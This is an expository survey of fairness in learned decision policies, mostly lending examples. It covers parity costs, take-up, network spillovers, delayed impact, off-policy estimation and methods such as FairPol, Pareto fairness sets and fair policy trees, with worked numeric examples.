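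Nilforoshan and colleagues also favour a consequentialist approach but acknowledge that, in practice, it is hard to estimate the effects of decisions and to find out what people prefer. Persson, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, show that averaging a model's predicted effects over the members of a group does not generally give the group's true average effect, even with a correctly specified model and data from a randomised experiment. A lender that relies on such averages could therefore misjudge which group its policy makes worse off. Persson and colleagues propose a correction, but it can change who gets the treatment and reduce profits.

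Some people object more fundamentally that equal treatment should limit what a lender may do to achieve good results. Under a consequentialist objective, a large enough gain in salaries always justifies refusing a woman a loan because of her gender. Someone also has to choose λ, and the bank, its successful applicants and the people it turns down would probably choose very different numbers.

### When parity is cheap

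Equalising decision rates can have very little effect on a policy's overall benefit. In *Signed Exposure*, Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues (2026) studied automated agents that start conversations with users of a dating platform. They used a survey of 2,499 users to estimate how likely each person was to welcome such contact. On average, women were 0.30 standard deviations less receptive than men. If the platform can contact 10% of users and chooses the most receptive, its contact rate for women is 54% of its rate for men. Equalising the rates reduces the number of welcome contacts by 2.3%. If the platform can contact half of all users, the reduction is 0.2%.

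The loss is small because it depends on people at the margin. To move towards equal rates, the platform drops the least receptive man on its list and adds the most receptive woman who is not yet on it. If he has an 80% probability of welcoming contact and she has a 79% probability, the swap reduces the expected number of welcome contacts by 0.01, whatever the averages for women and men. Leshchikova and colleagues prove that the loss from a small step towards parity is proportional to the difference between these two probabilities. The two are about equal under the unrestricted policy, so the first swaps lose almost nothing. Later swaps lose more, but the difference stays small because the two groups overlap so much here.

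The lender with 100 loans has no such near-ties, and every swap costs 2,000 dollars. Moving from no loans for women to an even split takes 50 swaps and loses 100,000 dollars, a sixth of the total gain. The difference between the group averages gives the right cost here only because everyone within a group is the same.

A small total loss can still fall much more heavily on one group. To contact women as often as men, the platform has to contact women who are less likely to want it. With a budget of 10%, women then receive 1.69 times as many unwanted contacts per person as men. Unwanted contacts are equal when the platform contacts women at 70% of the rate for men. It can equalise both contacts and unwanted contacts only if the most receptive tenth of women are, on average, as receptive as the most receptive tenth of men. These figures come from what people on one platform said they would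 welcome, and their behaviour may differ.

Errors in the estimates can hide the burden on women. In a simulation based on the survey, Leshchikova and colleagues doubled the measurement error in women's scores. More women then got misleadingly high scores, and their contact rate rose from 62% to 90% of men's. Their unwanted contacts rose from 73% to 161% of men's. An auditor who checked only the contact rates would conclude that the platform had become fairer to women.

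## What changes when people can decline, influence one another or face later decisions?

In the lending examples so far, every applicant takes the loan the lender offers, the loan affects nobody else, and the lender decides only once. When one of these assumptions fails, a lender can treat women and men identically and still create or widen a gap between them.

### An offer is not yet a loan

Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for loans that would raise any borrower's salary by 5,000 dollars. The lender can afford 90 loans. Men accept 90% of offers and women accept 60%, perhaps because the paperwork is harder for them. If the lender makes 60 offers to each group, 54 men and 36 women take loans, so the average gain across all applicants is 2,700 dollars for men and 1,800 for women. For each group to receive 45 loans, the lender has to make 75 offers to women and 50 to men.

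Zhou (2023), in *Optimal and Fair Encouragement Policy Evaluation and Learning*, studies policies like this, where an organisation can only recommend a treatment and someone else decides whether it happens. If the recommendation affects the outcome only through the treatment, its effect on a person is

(rise in the chance of treatment) × (treatment effect)

An analyst who treats the offer as the action and ignores who accepts it gets the right group values but does not see who gets the treatment. Zhou therefore treats access and average outcomes as separate concerns and caps the difference between the groups' take-up rates. The best policy under the cap adds a bonus to the estimated treatment effect for one group and subtracts a penalty for the other, which violates the conditional version of action fairness. A lender that must ignore gender can raise women's take-up only by favouring people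 with covariates that are more common among women who respond to offers.

Zhou applied the method to the Oregon health insurance experiment, in which a lottery offered low-income adults the chance to enrol in Medicaid, a public insurance programme. White people were substantially more likely than others to enrol when eligible, even when the estimated effect on their doctor visits was the same. Narrowing take-up gaps of about 6 percentage points by race and 4 by gender lowered the objective, which combined enrolments and doctor visits, by only 0.01 or 0.02 from roughly 4.3. But Zhou weighted a visit twice as heavily as an enrolment, a choice the paper describes as arbitrary, and more visits do not always mean better health.

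The treatment can also be a burden. In American courts, an algorithm may recommend that a defendant await trial under supervision, such as electronic monitoring, but a judge decides. Zhou found that judges responded differently to the recommendation for different groups, even when the estimated effect on court attendance was the same. Equalising supervision rates by race could greatly reduce the supervision of non-white defendants with little loss in the objective. Gender offered much less room for improvement. Zhou calls this analysis exploratory, because the judges probably knew things about defendants that are not in the data. The method also assumes that people will respond to new recommendations as they did to the old ones.

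A lender cannot tell from take-up rates why people decline. If women turn down loans because they can borrow more cheaply elsewhere, equalising the number of loans takes loans away from men who want them and does little for women. If women decline because applying requires three visits to a branch during working hours, the offers were never really equal, and the lender should fix the application before changing who gets an offer.

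### Benefits that pass between friends

A person may also benefit from someone else's treatment. An online platform might give some users, called seeds, direct access to a new service that also helps their friends. *Decoupling Procedural and Outcome Fairness in Seed Allocation for Influence Maximization* (Du, Meng and colleagues, 2026) shows how equal access can then lead to unequal outcomes.

Their example has two groups, three men and three women. The men are all friends with one another. Two of the women are friends, and the third has no friends in the network. Each seed adds one unit to their own outcome and one to each friend's.

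With one seed in each group, all three men gain one unit, so they average 1. The women average 2/3 if the seed is one of the two friends, because the third woman gets nothing. Making her a seed too raises the women's average to 1, but then two thirds of the women have direct access, compared with one third of the men. The platform cannot equalise both access and outcomes unless it selects nobody. With only two seeds, it cannot equalise the averages.

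For larger networks, Du and colleagues assume that friendships form at random, with different chances for two men, two women, and a man and a woman. They also assume that the platform picks seeds without looking at the network. Let r₁ and r₀ be the shares of men and women who become seeds. The expected gap between men's and women's average outcomes is then

E[V₁ − V₀] = a(r₁ − r₀) + b·r₀

The first term is the allocation part, which disappears when access is equal. The second is the structural part, which remains. (The earlier split into baseline, response and composition assumed no spillovers, so it has no such term.) For two groups of m people each,

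a = β + γ[(m − 1)p₁ − mq]

b = γ(m − 1)(p₁ − p₀)

Here β is a seed's direct gain, γ is the gain from each friend who is a seed, p₁ is the chance that two men are friends, p₀ is the chance that two women are, and q is the chance that a man and a woman are.

Now suppose the number of seeds is fixed, and let r̄ be the share of all users who become seeds. If men's rate exceeds women's by d, women's rate is r̄ − d/2, and the gap becomes

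b·r̄ + c·d, where c = a − b/2

If the platform tolerates an access difference of up to t in either direction, and has enough seeds to create it, the lowest possible expected gap is

max{0, b·r̄ − |c|·t}

In one set of simulations, Du and colleagues modeled a platform with 100 seeds and a population of 500 men and 500 women. Two men were three times as likely to be friends as two women. Each seed gained 1 unit, and each friend of a seed gained 0.3. With equal access, the formula predicts a gap of 0.599, and the measured gap was 0.586. Allowing a 5-point difference in access lowered the measured gap to 0.291.

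According to the formula, the gap reaches zero at a difference of about 9.6 points, which means 26 male seeds and 74 female ones. Men lose more than women gain, because female seeds have fewer friends to pass the benefit on to. Men's average falls from 1.07 to 0.63, while women's rises from 0.47 to 0.63.

The correction can also favor the group that is already ahead. If friendships between men and women are common enough, c is negative and a male seed helps more women than men, so the platform must give more seeds to men to close the gap. Suppose two men have a 3% chance of being friends, two women 1%, and a man and a woman 5%. With the other numbers unchanged, equal access puts men ahead by 0.30. Giving women extra seeds would widen that gap, while giving 71 seeds to men and 29 to women closes it.

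All of this assumes that each additional seeded friend adds the same benefit. If the benefit depends instead on the share of a person's friends who are seeds, people with few friends are no worse off than people with many, and only those with no friends miss out. The gap at equal access in the simulations was then only around 0.001. The platform therefore has to know how the benefit spreads before it can tell whether there is a gap to correct.

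### Choosing seeds with the network in view

A platform that can see who is friends with whom can also choose which people in each group become seeds. Du and colleagues' method sets the number of seeds for each group, then swaps people within groups to narrow the outcome gap. The table compares it with giving both groups equal access and picking the best-connected people in each. The method could let access differ between groups by up to 10 points, and it brought the outcome gap below 0.001 in all four networks.

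| Network | Outcome gap at equal access | Access difference after correction | Total outcome kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, random friendships | 0.73 | 7.9 points | 85% |
| Synthetic, a few very popular members | 0.57 | 10.0 points | 74% |
| BlogCatalog | 0.40 | 2.0 points | 99.7% |
| Flickr | 0.64 | 6.6 points | 96% |

On the first synthetic network, no choice of seeds could close the gap at equal access. The smallest gap averaged 0.130.

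The largest test used Pokec, a social network with 1.6 million users and 22.3 million friendships. The platform could choose 1% of users as seeds. Choosing the best-connected users, with equal shares of women and men, left a gap of 0.100. The method reduced the gap to 0.00000024 by changing only which women and men became seeds, and it kept 99.14% of the total outcome. A random choice with the same shares kept 12%.

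These results show that the method solves the problem as Du and colleagues set it up, but not that people on Pokec would benefit equally. The friendships are real, but the researchers chose the gains of 1 and 0.3 and did not measure outcomes. An older method they adapted for comparison did nearly as well on the first synthetic network, with a gap of 0.009 and about the same total.

When Du and colleagues let the benefit pass along chains of friends, the effect of the access limit depended on how easily the benefit spread. On the first synthetic network, with a 5% chance of transmission along each friendship, limiting the access difference to 1 point left a gap of 0.386, compared with 0.239 under a 50-point limit. With a 1% chance, the limit had too small an effect on every network to meet their criterion for a lasting gap.

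Equal access here means that men and women are chosen as seeds at equal rates, which is weaker than action fairness. The method chooses people partly by their own gender and partly by their friends' gender. A man with many male friends may lose his place to a man with more female friends, because the second man spreads more of the benefit to women. Someone who thinks equally situated people deserve the same decision could reasonably object, despite the equal rates.

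Some policies affect people without making decisions about them. *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* considers which American power plants should clean their emissions. Treating plants equally does little to ensure fairness to the people who breathe the air, so it makes more sense to judge this policy by its value to each group of people.

### Loans that change the next application

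A loan can also change the borrower's covariates before the next application. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) drew attention to this in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, when most research on fair prediction still looked at a single round of decisions. They asked how a bank's lending rule would change a disadvantaged group's average credit score.

Suppose a repaid loan adds 50 points to a borrower's score and a default takes away 100. A loan then raises the expected score if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. The bank gains 1 unit from a repaid loan and loses 4 from a default, so it wants a chance of at least 80%. It has 900 applicants from a majority group, of whom 540 have a 90% chance of repaying and 360 have a 50% chance. It also has 100 minority applicants, of whom 10 have a 90% chance, 20 have a 75% chance and 70 have a 50% chance.

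| Share of minority applicants who get a loan | Change in the minority's average score |
|---|---|
| 10% | +3.5 |
| 30% | +6.0 |
| 54% | 0 |
| 60% | −1.5 |

Without a fairness condition, the bank lends to 60% of the majority and 10% of the minority. If it must lend to both groups at the same rate, it profits most by lending to 60% of each, because it loses less on bad loans to a small minority than it would by refusing good applicants from the majority. The minority then gets six times as many loans, and its average score falls.

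Liu and colleagues proved that equal lending rates, whether among all applicants or only among those who would repay, can lead to improvement, stagnation or decline. In their model, an unrestricted bank never causes a decline if it is at least as cautious as borrowers need it to be, as in the example. They also found that equal rates are less likely to do harm if the bank underestimates how many minority applicants would repay, since some of the additional loans then go to people who can afford them.

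In the example, the minority's average score would rise most if the bank also lent to the 20 applicants with a 75% chance of repaying, but to no further applicants. In *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, Jabbari and Wang (2026) call such people investment candidates, because the bank expects to lose money on them but their scores are likely to rise. They require the groups' average scores to end up within a chosen distance of each other, which is a form of value fairness measured in levels.

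Meeting the fairness requirement in a single round can cost the bank nearly all of its profit, even if the groups start with almost identical scores. Over many rounds, simple policies of investing in people's scores can provably meet the requirement at a low cost. The bank takes the loss early and later profits from borrowers whose scores have improved. A real bank might be less willing to invest, because those borrowers can take their next loan from a competitor.

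### Can a lender that ignores gender close a gap over time?

Hu, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Long-Term Fair Decision Making through Deep Generative Models*, explain why ignoring a sensitive attribute can let a gap persist. In lending, for example, gender can affect people's future covariates through the lender's decisions and through routes the lender does not control, such as pay. To remove the gap, the lender's decisions must cancel out the effects of those other routes, which may be impossible if the decisions can't depend directly on gender.

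Suppose women and men start with the same savings, and unequal pay adds 1,000 dollars more to men's savings than to women's every year. A loan adds 1,000 dollars a year to any borrower's savings. The lender sees only savings and ignores gender.

1. In the first year, women and men have the same savings, so the lender gives them loans at the same rate. Men end the year 1,000 dollars ahead.
2. In later years, the lender can favour people with low savings, more of whom are women. But even if every woman and no man gets a loan, this only offsets that year's difference in pay.
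3. The gap therefore never falls below 1,000 dollars.

A lender that may use gender can prevent the gap by lending to every woman and no man from the start, but this greatly disadvantages men. If a loan added 3,000 dollars instead, a lender that ignored gender might be able to close the gap by favouring people with low savings. So action fairness and long-term value fairness do not always conflict. Whether they do depends on how much the decisions can affect people compared with other influences. Hu and colleagues do not prove when the gap can be closed, and leave that question to future research.

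Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, split the long-term gap in what people gain into three parts:

- a direct part, from the immediate effects of the lender's decisions
- a delayed part, from how earlier decisions change people's later circumstances
- a spurious part, which would exist if the lender refused everyone

They then consider benefit fairness, the principle that people who would benefit equally should be treated equally. If each size of benefit from a loan is equally common among women and men, benefit fairness removes the direct part of the gap. If large benefits are more common among men, benefit fairness gives men larger gains, and removing the direct part requires treating some people differently even though they would benefit equally. In simulated lending, Lear and Zhang's training method reduced the direct part more than the delayed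 part.

### How much must the decision maker know?

The results of Liu and colleagues and of Jabbari and Wang depend on a known model of the dynamics, so the bank must know how likely people with each score are to repay and how a loan will change their scores. If a default lowers borrowers' scores more than the bank expects, a policy meant to raise their scores can lower them. Liu and colleagues looked only one step ahead, partly because over longer periods the wider economy may matter more than the bank's decisions. Lear and Zhang estimated repayment chances from real loan data, but trained their policies in a simulation with fixed rules for how scores change.

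Hu and colleagues learn the dynamics from past records instead. They train a neural network to imitate how people's covariates change after each decision, then use it to generate data for training a fair policy. In their tests, their method did as well as or better than an earlier method that had the true equations, on both long-term fairness and direct discrimination. But they still need to know which variables affect which, and they assume that the process stays the same and has no hidden common causes. They also measured fairness on data from the same neural network used in training, so an error in the network could affect both training and testing.

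Another option is to record what happened to people after earlier predictions and set limits on that delayed impact. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) takes this approach and notes that some applications may need to meet both immediate and long-term fairness conditions.

Counterfactual fairness also requires the decision maker to estimate what each person's history would have been in another group. Wang and colleagues do this one step at a time, because an opioid patient's counterfactual pain this week depends on their counterfactual pain last week. They learn the dynamics from data. As with Nancy's test score, they hold fixed whatever group membership doesn't explain, and they assume that this part is added to the rest.

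Wang and colleagues' definition of fairness takes past decisions as given. If a biased system gave a Hispanic patient too few live calls with a counsellor in the first five weeks, the sixth week's decision has to be fair given those calls, but it does not have to make up for them. A stricter definition would require the same decision whatever calls the patient had received before. Wang and colleagues prefer the weaker one because nobody can undo the earlier decisions and the stricter one lowers the policy value. A patient still suffering from the earlier neglect may find this unconvincing.

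In the data from 207 patients, a policy that used ethnicity would have changed 39% of its decisions if the patient's ethnicity had been different. Leaving ethnicity out reduced this to 21%, and Wang and colleagues' method reduced it to 16%. The estimated values of the three policies were 56.87, 57.00 and 56.93 respectively, compared with 56.54 for random decisions. Each estimate varied by about 0.3 to 0.5 between repeated runs, so these data are not enough to establish how much value the fairer policy loses, or even that any of the policies is much better than random decisions.

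People may also change their behaviour because they expect a decision. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026), an authority uses an imperfect test to decide who has complied with a rule. Normally, if two groups comply at different rates, the test cannot have the same error rates for both and also be equally reliable for both when it flags someone. Penn and Patty prove that the authority can meet both conditions by changing the penalties until the groups comply at the same rate. Two people who receive the same decision may then face different penalties because of their group. The authority treats them alike if the action is defined as being fined, but not if it is defined as the size of the fine.

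## How is a policy learned under one or both criteria?

To learn a fair policy, a lender must first estimate each group's average under policies the lender has never used. It usually bases these estimates on past loan records, and the people who made those loans may have discriminated. The lender then searches for the policy with the best combination of value and fairness. Methods differ mainly in how they search, but errors in the estimates affect all of them.

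### Scoring past applicants

For any policy the lender is considering, Frauen and colleagues give each past applicant a score. The average score over all applicants estimates the policy value, and the average over women estimates women's group value. The scores use two kinds of estimate:

- μ₁(X, S) and μ₀(X, S), the average outcomes with and without a loan for people with those characteristics
- π_b(X, S), the propensity, which is the chance that the old lending practice gave such a person a loan

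The direct score relies entirely on predicted outcomes:

direct = π · μ₁ + (1 − π) · μ₀

The inverse-propensity score relies on the outcomes people actually had:

inverse-propensity = w · Y

The weight w is π/π_b for someone who got a loan and (1 − π)/(1 − π_b) for someone who did not. People get more weight if the new policy is likely to make the decision they received and the old practice was unlikely to make it.

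The doubly robust score starts from the prediction and corrects it by the weighted prediction error:

doubly robust = direct + w · (Y − μ_A)

Here μ_A is the predicted outcome under the decision the person received.

Suppose the records contain 100 women with high grades. The old lender gave loans to 20 of them, chosen at random, and these 20 earned 40,000 dollars on average. The new policy would lend to all 100. Each borrower has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, so the 20 borrowers stand in for all 100 women. The lender may make two mistakes. Its salary model, fitted mostly to men, may predict 43,000 dollars for these women, and the lender may estimate their old chance of a loan at 25% instead of 20%. The table shows the estimated average salary if the lender makes one or both mistakes.

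| What the lender gets wrong | Direct | Inverse-propensity | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Salary model | 43,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Propensity | 40,000 | 32,000 | 40,000 |
| Both | 43,000 | 32,000 | 40,600 |

The doubly robust estimate is right if either the salary model or the weights are right, and if both are wrong, their errors multiply. In the last row, the salary model is off by 3,000 dollars and the weights are 20% too small, so the estimate is off by 600 dollars. But a large enough error in the propensity can make the correction harmful. If the lender estimated the old chance of a loan at 5%, the weights would be four times their correct size and the doubly robust estimate would be 31,000 dollars, which is worse than the direct estimate.

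Frauen and colleagues allow any of the three scores. Bian and colleagues use predicted outcomes, as in the direct score, while Chen and colleagues use inverse-propensity weights. The method by Bearth and colleagues works with any score.

### What past discrimination does to the estimates

All three scores depend on the same assumptions about the records. The most demanding is ignorability, which means that among people with the same recorded characteristics, who got a loan must be unrelated to how they would have fared with or without one.

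In their preprint, Frauen and colleagues state this assumption for people with the same covariates. In the conference version, they correct it to people with the same covariates and the same sensitive attribute. The correction matters when the old lender discriminated. Suppose it lent to most men with high grades but to few women with the same grades, and that women earn less whether or not they borrow. Borrowers with high grades are then mostly men, so an analyst who ignores gender will credit the loans with a salary difference they did not cause. A lender may therefore need to keep gender in the data it learns from, even if the policy it learns is not allowed to use it.

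Keeping gender doesn't help if the old lender acted on something nobody recorded. Suppose loan officers interviewed applicants and lent only to exceptionally motivated women, but applied no such test to men. Suppose also that the women who borrowed would have earned 3,000 dollars more than the average female applicant even without the loan. For a policy of lending to everyone, all three scores would then overstate women's average by 3,000 dollars and estimate men's correctly. If men's true average under that policy were 3,000 dollars higher than women's, the estimated gap would be zero, and more records of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake.

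Another assumption, positivity, is that every kind of applicant had some chance of getting a loan and some chance of being refused. Past discrimination is most likely to violate this assumption for the group that a fairness criterion is supposed to help. If the old lender never lent to women with low grades, the records contain no outcomes for such women with a loan. A salary model will still predict what they would earn with a loan, but it has to extrapolate from men or from women with high grades.

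A small but nonzero chance of a loan can also make estimates unreliable. If the chance was 1%, each borrower stands in for 100 people, so one unusual salary can noticeably shift a group's estimated value. The error bounds by Frauen and colleagues reflect this through a constant that depends on η, the smallest chance any applicant had of receiving either decision. The constant is 1 for the direct score, 1/(2η) for the inverse-propensity score and (η + 1)/η for the doubly robust score. If η is 5%, these are 1, 10 and 21. This comparison makes the direct score look safer than it is, because the bounds assume that the salary model is exactly right.

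The last assumption, consistency, is that past borrowers had the same outcomes they would have had with a loan under the new policy. It fails if women used to get smaller loans or worse terms than the new policy would offer them.

### Small groups are harder to protect

A policy that looks fair in the records may not be fair in the population. Frauen and colleagues bound how far the lowest group value can fall below its estimate. With a chosen level of confidence, the shortfall is at most

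(2CK/ν) · [R + √(8 log(2m/p)/n) + a further term for uncertainty about group sizes]

Here C is the largest possible size of an outcome, K is the constant for the chosen score, n is the number of records, m is the number of groups and p is part of the allowed chance of error. R measures how flexible the set of candidate policies is, and a more flexible set can fit more of the noise. The important quantity is ν, a lower limit on every group's share of the population. The corresponding bound for the overall policy value doesn't contain ν, so a lender can have plenty of data to estimate the policy value but far too little to check the value gap.

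The bound also requires a minimum number of records. With two groups and a 5% allowance for error in their estimated sizes, 14 records are enough if the groups are equally large. The minimum is about 2,100 if the smaller group is 5% of the population and about 55,000 if it is 1%.

These figures are pessimistic. When the smaller group's share falls from 50% to 5%, the factor 1/ν grows tenfold, but the standard error of that group's average grows only about 3.2-fold, assuming outcomes vary as much as before. Noise in a small group is still a problem for training. If the true gap is zero and its estimate has a standard error of $1,000, the absolute value of the estimated gap will average about $800. A lender that penalises this gap may change its policy to correct a disadvantage that doesn't exist.

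### Individual predictions that are wrong on average for a group

Averaging a model's predicted treatment effects over women may not give women's true average gain, even if the data come from a randomised experiment. One reason Persson and colleagues give is that the software fits the model to the whole population and uses regularisation, which limits how much the predictions vary, to avoid fitting noise.

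Suppose a loan adds 1,000 dollars to women's salaries and 3,000 dollars to men's, and that 20% of applicants are women. The average gain is 2,600 dollars. If regularisation pulls each prediction halfway towards that average, the model predicts 1,800 dollars for women and 2,800 for men. The average prediction is still 2,600 dollars, but the estimated difference between the groups is 1,000 dollars instead of 2,000.

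Adding gender to the model doesn't necessarily solve this, because regularisation can shrink or remove its influence too. Training separate models for women and men leaves less data for each. Many organisations choose the groups only after building the model, or can't use the group variable in training because of privacy rules.

In an experiment, the analyst can compare the outcomes of treated and untreated women and subtract the average predicted effect for women from the difference. Persson and colleagues test whether this discrepancy is larger than chance would explain. In a small group, much of the discrepancy is noise, so correcting the predictions by the full amount can make them less accurate. The researchers therefore apply only part of the correction, and they apply less of it when the estimated discrepancies are noisier.

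Averaging doubly robust scores within each group has a similar effect, because it corrects each group's average using the prediction errors of that group's members. In an experiment, the analyst knows the propensities, so the estimated group values are right on average even if the outcome model is wrong. With ordinary loan records, the analyst has to estimate the propensities, so this protection depends on how accurate those estimates are.

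### FairPol hides the sensitive attribute before it trains a policy

FairPol, a method from Frauen and colleagues, uses neural networks, which are flexible functions whose settings a computer adjusts to reduce a measure of error called a loss. It has two stages, the first for action fairness and the second for value fairness.

The first stage replaces each applicant's covariates with a short list of numbers, Φ(X), called a representation. The aim is for Φ(X) to be informative about outcomes but independent of gender. Any policy that uses only Φ(X) is then independent of gender too, whatever it does with those numbers. Three networks take part:

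1. The representation network turns the covariates into Φ(X).
2. The outcome network predicts Y from Φ(X).
3. The detector predicts gender from Φ(X).

Training alternates between two kinds of adjustment. One improves the detector. The other changes the representation and outcome networks to reduce

(error in predicting Y) + γ · (confusion loss)

The confusion loss for an applicant is the average, over the groups, of −log(the probability the detector assigns to that group). With two groups, it is 0.69 if the detector assigns 50% to each and 1.20 if it assigns 90% to one and 10% to the other. Minimising this loss therefore removes clues to gender from Φ(X). A higher γ puts more emphasis on removing these clues and less on predicting Y.

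Suppose 20% of applicants are women and Φ(X) contains no information about gender. A well-trained detector will then assign every applicant a 20% chance of being a woman, and the confusion loss will be 0.92. If Φ(X) contained any information about gender, the average confusion loss against a well-trained detector would be higher. So the method doesn't need groups of equal size, although Frauen and colleagues describe its target as equal probabilities.

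This stage has two weak points. First, Φ(X) may still depend on gender even if the detector fails to predict it, because a better detector might succeed. Second, the outcome network predicts salaries, while the lender needs to know who would benefit from a loan. A covariate can help predict the benefit without helping to predict average salaries, and nothing in the training objective preserves such a covariate. Frauen and colleagues note that in the extreme case, the representation excludes all the covariates and the policy must give everyone the same chance of a loan.

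### Penalising the gap or raising the lowest value

The second stage keeps the representation fixed and trains another network to turn Φ(X) into a chance of getting a loan. For action fairness alone, the objective is the estimated policy value, V̂(π). For the equal-value rule, it is

V̂(π) − λ · (largest estimated gap between two groups)

and for the max-min rule, it is the lowest estimated group value. A lender that only wants value fairness can skip the first stage and train on the original covariates and gender.

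The penalty in this objective doesn't correspond exactly to the equal-value rule. The rule sets a cap on the gap, while λ is the amount of policy value the lender would give up to reduce the gap by one unit. The first loan example, in which a loan helps only men with high grades, shows why this matters. If the policy ignores gender and refuses everyone with low grades, the objective is

0.6 + 0.2π(H) − λ · |1.5π(H) − 0.5|

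where π(H) is the chance of a loan for people with high grades. If λ is below about 0.13, the best choice is to lend to all of them, which leaves a gap of 1. If λ is above that, the best choice is to lend to a third of them, which leaves no gap. A lender that wants to cap the gap at 0.5 should lend to two thirds of them, but no value of λ makes this the only best choice.

With more varied applicants, the jumps are usually smaller. The lender can also choose at random between the policies on either side of a jump. Here, using each policy for half the applicants gives exactly the two-thirds rate. In either case, the lender has to check the estimated gap after training, because choosing λ doesn't guarantee that the gap stays under any particular cap.

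The published error bound for this objective doesn't contain the penalty weight λ, although the proof multiplies the error in the group values by 2λ. The proof therefore establishes this bound only for λ up to 1. A larger λ also makes the objective more sensitive to errors in the group values.

### Double fairness learning searches for the fairest policies first

Bian and colleagues don't hide anything from the policy. They measure both kinds of unfairness and search for policies that do well on both. Their measure of action unfairness, Δ₁, is the mean squared difference between the chances of a loan for women and men with the same covariates. Their measure of value unfairness is

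Δ₂(π) = E[(f^π(1, X) − f^π(0, X))²]

where f^π(s, x) is the expected outcome under the policy for people in group s with covariates x.

Estimating Δ₂ requires predicting an outcome for both genders at every applicant's covariates. If hardly any women have the covariates of a typical male applicant, the model has to extrapolate to predict outcomes for such women. The counterfactual version avoids comparing people with the same covariates, but it requires estimating counterfactual covariates, such as the score Nancy would have had as a man.

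A policy belongs to what Bian and colleagues call the Pareto fairness set if no other policy is at least as fair on both measures and fairer on one. An obvious way to find such policies is to minimise a weighted sum, wΔ₁ + (1 − w)Δ₂, for many weights w between 0 and 1. This can miss some of them, just as weighted averages of the groups' welfare can miss efficient policies. Suppose a lender is choosing between three policies:

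| Policy | Δ₁ | Δ₂ | Weighted sum at w = 0.5 | Larger weighted term at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| C | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

None of the three is at least as fair as another on both measures, so all three belong to the set. But B never has the lowest weighted sum, because it beats A only when w/(1 − w) is below 0.1 and beats C only when that ratio is above about 0.27.

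The weighted Tchebycheff method minimises the larger of the two weighted terms instead of their sum:

max{wΔ₁, (1 − w)Δ₂}

B is now best for weights between about 0.40 and 0.64, A for higher weights, and C for lower ones, so the search finds all three. If several policies tie at some weight, the method keeps those with the lowest Δ₁ + Δ₂, which removes any that only match the others on the larger term and are worse on the smaller one.

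Here too, the advantage disappears if the lender can choose between policies by lottery. Suppose it follows A for a random 60% of applicants and C for the rest. A treats women and men with the same covariates alike, so only C contributes to Δ₁, which is 0.4² × 1 = 0.16 for the mixture. Δ₂ is at most 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.62. The mixture is fairer than B on both measures. The Tchebycheff search is useful when the lender must make definite decisions or use a simple type of rule, such as the linear rules in the simulations by Bian and colleagues.

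Once it has the set, the method picks the policy in it with the highest policy value. In practice, the computer does the following for each of a number of weights, such as ten:

1. It finds the lowest possible value of the larger weighted term.
2. Among policies within a small margin of that, it finds the lowest Δ₁ + Δ₂.
3. Among policies within the margin on both counts, it finds the one with the highest estimated policy value.

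It then compares the policies selected for the different weights and returns the one with the highest estimated value. The margin allows for estimation error and shrinks as the number of records grows. Bian and colleagues set it to a constant times √(log n / n) when the outcome model has the correct form. With 200 records and a constant of 1, the margin is about 0.16, which is large for measures like Δ₁ that range from 0 to 1. In small samples, the policy value can therefore influence the choice of policy more than the definition of the set implies.

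### Fairness comes before value

Apart from that margin, the method considers policy value only after it has found the fairest policies, whereas Viviano and Bradic's method does the reverse. A doubly fair policy has zero on both measures, so if one exists, every policy that isn't doubly fair drops out of the set, and the method chooses a doubly fair policy however low its value. In the earlier salary example, the only doubly fair policy refuses two thirds of applicants. Given enough data, the method selects that policy, even though lending to everyone would leave both women and men better off. A lender willing to accept a small gap to avoid this loss has no way to specify that in the method.

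If no doubly fair policy exists, the method can select a policy that is very unfair on one criterion. In the table above, C makes opposite decisions about women and men with the same covariates, which is the greatest possible action unfairness. It still belongs to the set because its value unfairness is the lowest, and the method selects it if it also has the highest policy value. A decision maker who finds that unacceptable has to exclude such policies before the search starts, for example by setting a limit on Δ₁.

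Bian and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the value of the learned policy approaches that of the best policy in the true set as the number of records grows. The rate depends on how quickly the outcome models improve. In the counterfactual version, estimating the counterfactual covariates adds an error that grows with the number of covariates. One assumption is that policies far from the set do clearly worse in the search, so noise can't easily make a quite different policy look like a member.

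### Fair policies that a caseworker can read

Staff may be unable to apply or explain a policy if it is a neural network. Bearth and colleagues therefore use policy trees, which reach a decision through a few questions, such as whether a job seeker's previous earnings were below some threshold. The software searches all trees up to a given size for the one with the highest estimated value.

To make the tree fair, the method first replaces each person's value on a feature with their rank within their own group. A woman with median earnings among women gets 0.5, and so does a man with median earnings among men. The ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups, so a single adjusted feature on its own contains no information about gender.

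A tree that sends everyone with an earnings rank below 0.5 to a computer course is fair but hard to read. After training, Bearth and colleagues convert the rank threshold back into francs for each gender. If median earnings are 50,000 francs for women and 62,000 for men, women who earn less than 50,000 and men who earn less than 62,000 get the course. The caseworker uses a separate tree for each gender, with the same questions but different thresholds.

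These trees show that the policy uses gender. A woman who earned 55,000 francs doesn't get the course, but a man who earned the same does. The policy violates the conditional version of action fairness and the definition by Frauen and colleagues, which bans using the sensitive attribute. Bearth and colleagues cite that definition but require only that the decision be independent of the attribute. FairPol satisfies the ban because its representation network receives only the covariates.

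When a feature has few possible values, the method must break ties at random. Suppose 40% of women and 20% of men have no vocational qualification. The method gives those women random ranks between 0 and 0.4 and those men random ranks between 0 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.3 then selects 30% of each gender, made up of three quarters of the women without a qualification, all of the men without one, and one in eight of the men with one.

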